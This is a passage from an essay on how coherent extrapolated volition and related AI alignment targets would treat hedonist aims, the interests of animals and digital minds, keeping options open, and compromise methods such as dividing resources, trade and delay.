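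The AI would predict how people's wishes would change in this way and act where the predicted wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now.

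Under the same rule, the AI would try to keep an unfamiliar kind of bliss possible, but might not pursue it until people could understand why they should want it. Someone who cares only about experience might find this too cautious, though she would probably welcome the proposal's likely effect on severe pain, which almost everyone would still want to end after thinking about it.

A hedonist may also disagree with supporters of coherent extrapolated volition about what counts as failure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, warns that people left to themselves might have accidentally "blissed themselves out" within a thousand years by altering their brains. A hedonist might consider that a good outcome, even though it was accidental.

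It isn't clear that reflection would lead people to the same views. Forethought compares reflection to a long walk in which people set out from one spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which physical systems feel it and which experiences are best.

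If Rawlette is right that goodness is part of how pleasure feels, then having the best experiences might lead people to agree that they are good. Forethought takes this kind of view seriously but cautions that the best experiences may be so alien that people alive today couldn't have them without becoming a different kind of being. Most people would then have no selfish reason to create them.

### Whether to count only human wishes

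Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the wishes of living humans. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that this could neglect everyone else who can suffer. If a company built an AI to follow only what its chief executive would want on reflection, the executive might turn out to care about all of humanity, but few people would want to rely on that. Moret thinks animals and digital minds would be in the same position under Yudkowsky's proposal.

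The risk is greater because people already cause farmed animals immense suffering for the sake of taste. An AI that served human wishes might spread wild animals to other planets for people who love nature, or run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. Moret would have the AI extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, though he says it isn't clear that trying this would be best in practice.

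Arbital offers defenders of the original proposal several replies:

- If people ought to care about animals, they will come to care on reflection, and the AI will act on it. If they ought not to, including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent.
- Animals' extrapolated wishes might be terrible. They might, for example, want to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.
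- Giving every living human an equal say is a simple rule that could prevent a fight over who controls the AI. Animals can't take part in that fight or withdraw their support.
- A small group that cares strongly about animals could outweigh a large group that hardly cares either way.

Arbital concedes that the replies about mistakes and terrible wishes would also justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. The case for stopping at humans therefore rests mainly on fairness among those who could object. But the proposal also includes young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because they will live in the future the AI shapes. That reason also applies to many animals and digital minds.

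Whether a caring minority could protect animals depends on how much everyone else stands to gain. Suppose 5 people in 100 oppose a cruel practice with a strength of 30 each, and the other 95 favour it with a strength of 1 each. The opponents win, 150 to 95. If the others favour it with a strength of 2 each, the opponents lose, 150 to 190. The animals' suffering counts only through the people who care about it. For someone whose aim is better experience, this is a basic fault in the proposal.

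Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that a selfish majority might vote to let people create innocent minds and torture them. He thought changing the procedure to prevent this would be dangerous, and suggested letting someone look at the result and switch the AI off if necessary. He also thought humanity could decide later whether to include chimpanzees. A proposal on Arbital goes further and adds a yes-or-no vote on the result, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If the vote is no, the AI repeats the process without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power.

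Moret's version would protect animals more directly, but it still differs from aiming at better experience because it counts what beings would want rather than how they feel. A hen might, on reflection, want something other than to feel good. Counting every mind's wishes also lets anyone who can copy digital minds gain votes, unless the rules prevent it.

### Keeping options open

Yudkowsky hoped his proposal would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up" instead of deciding its whole future. Someone who wants better experience has strong reasons to support such a pause before any irreversible choice. Nobody can yet measure valence directly or tell which machines feel anything, so turning a galaxy into hedonium now might fill it with machines that feel nothing. People have also explored very few of the experiences that might be possible.

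Keeping options open conflicts with the aim when waiting prolongs suffering. Forethought reports that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, and these animals gain nothing from a long period of reflection. Better treatment for hens or for people with cluster headaches closes off very few options, so people can pursue it while putting off larger decisions.

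Some options may also be worth closing. A person with a suffering-focused view might want a permanent ban on building minds in order to torture them. Someone who prioritizes keeping options open would at least hesitate to make the ban permanent, since a badly written one could also forbid valuable kinds of mind.

### Acting while people disagree

Even if these disagreements last, people can often act in ways that give each side much of what it wants. These methods can all make mistakes hard to undo, each in a different way.

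| Method | For someone who cares only about experience | For someone with other goals | How it could fix an error in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing resources | A share to fill with the best experience she can produce | A share for rich lives, wilderness or worship | The first owners may keep control forever |
| Trade between moral views | More bliss or less suffering, in return for things she doesn't value | Protection for what matters most to them | Unbreakable contracts may outlast the reasons for them |
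| Reversible steps | A chance to find out what feels best | A chance to stop if they are losing something they value | People may change so much that they no longer want to go back |
| Delay | Time to learn how to measure experience | Time to reflect and to persuade others | Those in power may use the time to entrench their values |

Dividing resources works best when people want different amounts, as in Pearce's compromise over hedonium. In Forethought's version, one group gets the Milky Way for a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians get all the other galaxies. If both groups want as many galaxies as possible, an equal division gives each only half of what it could have had.

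Dividing also leaves a hedonist without influence over other shares, whose owners might create minds that suffer. Under majority rule, by contrast, voters might ban the best experiences as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. A hedonist would therefore do best under rules that forbid extreme suffering everywhere but otherwise let each group live as it likes.

Trade can do better than division when the same beings satisfy two people with different values. Suppose a region of space could hold either blissful beings, worth 100 to a hedonist and nothing to someone who values wisdom, or wise beings, worth nothing to the hedonist and 100 to the other person. Dividing the region equally gives each person 50. If they could fill it with beings who were both blissful and wise, worth 80 to each of them, they would both gain. If combining the two goods lowered both values to 30,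 they should divide the region instead.

Forethought suggests beings that are both blissful and wise as a possible compromise, but expects such compromises to be rare between views on which more resources are always better. The best way to use energy to produce pleasure is probably very specialised, and so is the best way to use it to produce wisdom. People with similar views may even have the least to offer each other. Two people who worship different gods can each make a better deal with an environmentalist than with one another. Similarly, two hedonists who disagree about which state is the most blissful may have little to trade.

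The results also depend on when people bargain and what happens if they fail to agree. People who don't yet have a comfortable life may be satisfied with a small share of the universe. Once they are very rich, they may still want only things they can never have enough of, such as more galaxies, and a hedonist would then have to give up more to trade with them.

A note added to Arbital's page in 2023 explains how threats of suffering can make a failed negotiation disastrous. Suppose that if talks fail, one person chosen at random gets control of everything. Of the people who might be chosen, 99% would create a heaven worth 1, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. The expected value is −0.01, so everyone else would do slightly better to give the 1% all the resources in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. The note concludes that bargaining shouldn't start from this kind of random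 choice.

Reversible steps avoid such all-or-nothing deals, but they work only if people notice when something has gone wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be satisfied with mediocre lives. If everyone reported being content, a hedonist might not notice a loss of intense joy, and someone who values knowledge might not notice a loss of curiosity. One precaution would be to let some communities remain unchanged and give them a say in whether the others go further.

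The value of a delay depends on when it happens. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant argued for pausing AI development immediately, so that researchers could improve AI's moral reasoning before people came to rely on its advice. Another replied that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help with the research, and preferred an international pause in two years to one now. Waiting for better AI is risky, because people may make decisions in the meantime that a later pause can't reverse. A delay in settling space would also fail if anything like Carlsmith's locusts kept expanding.
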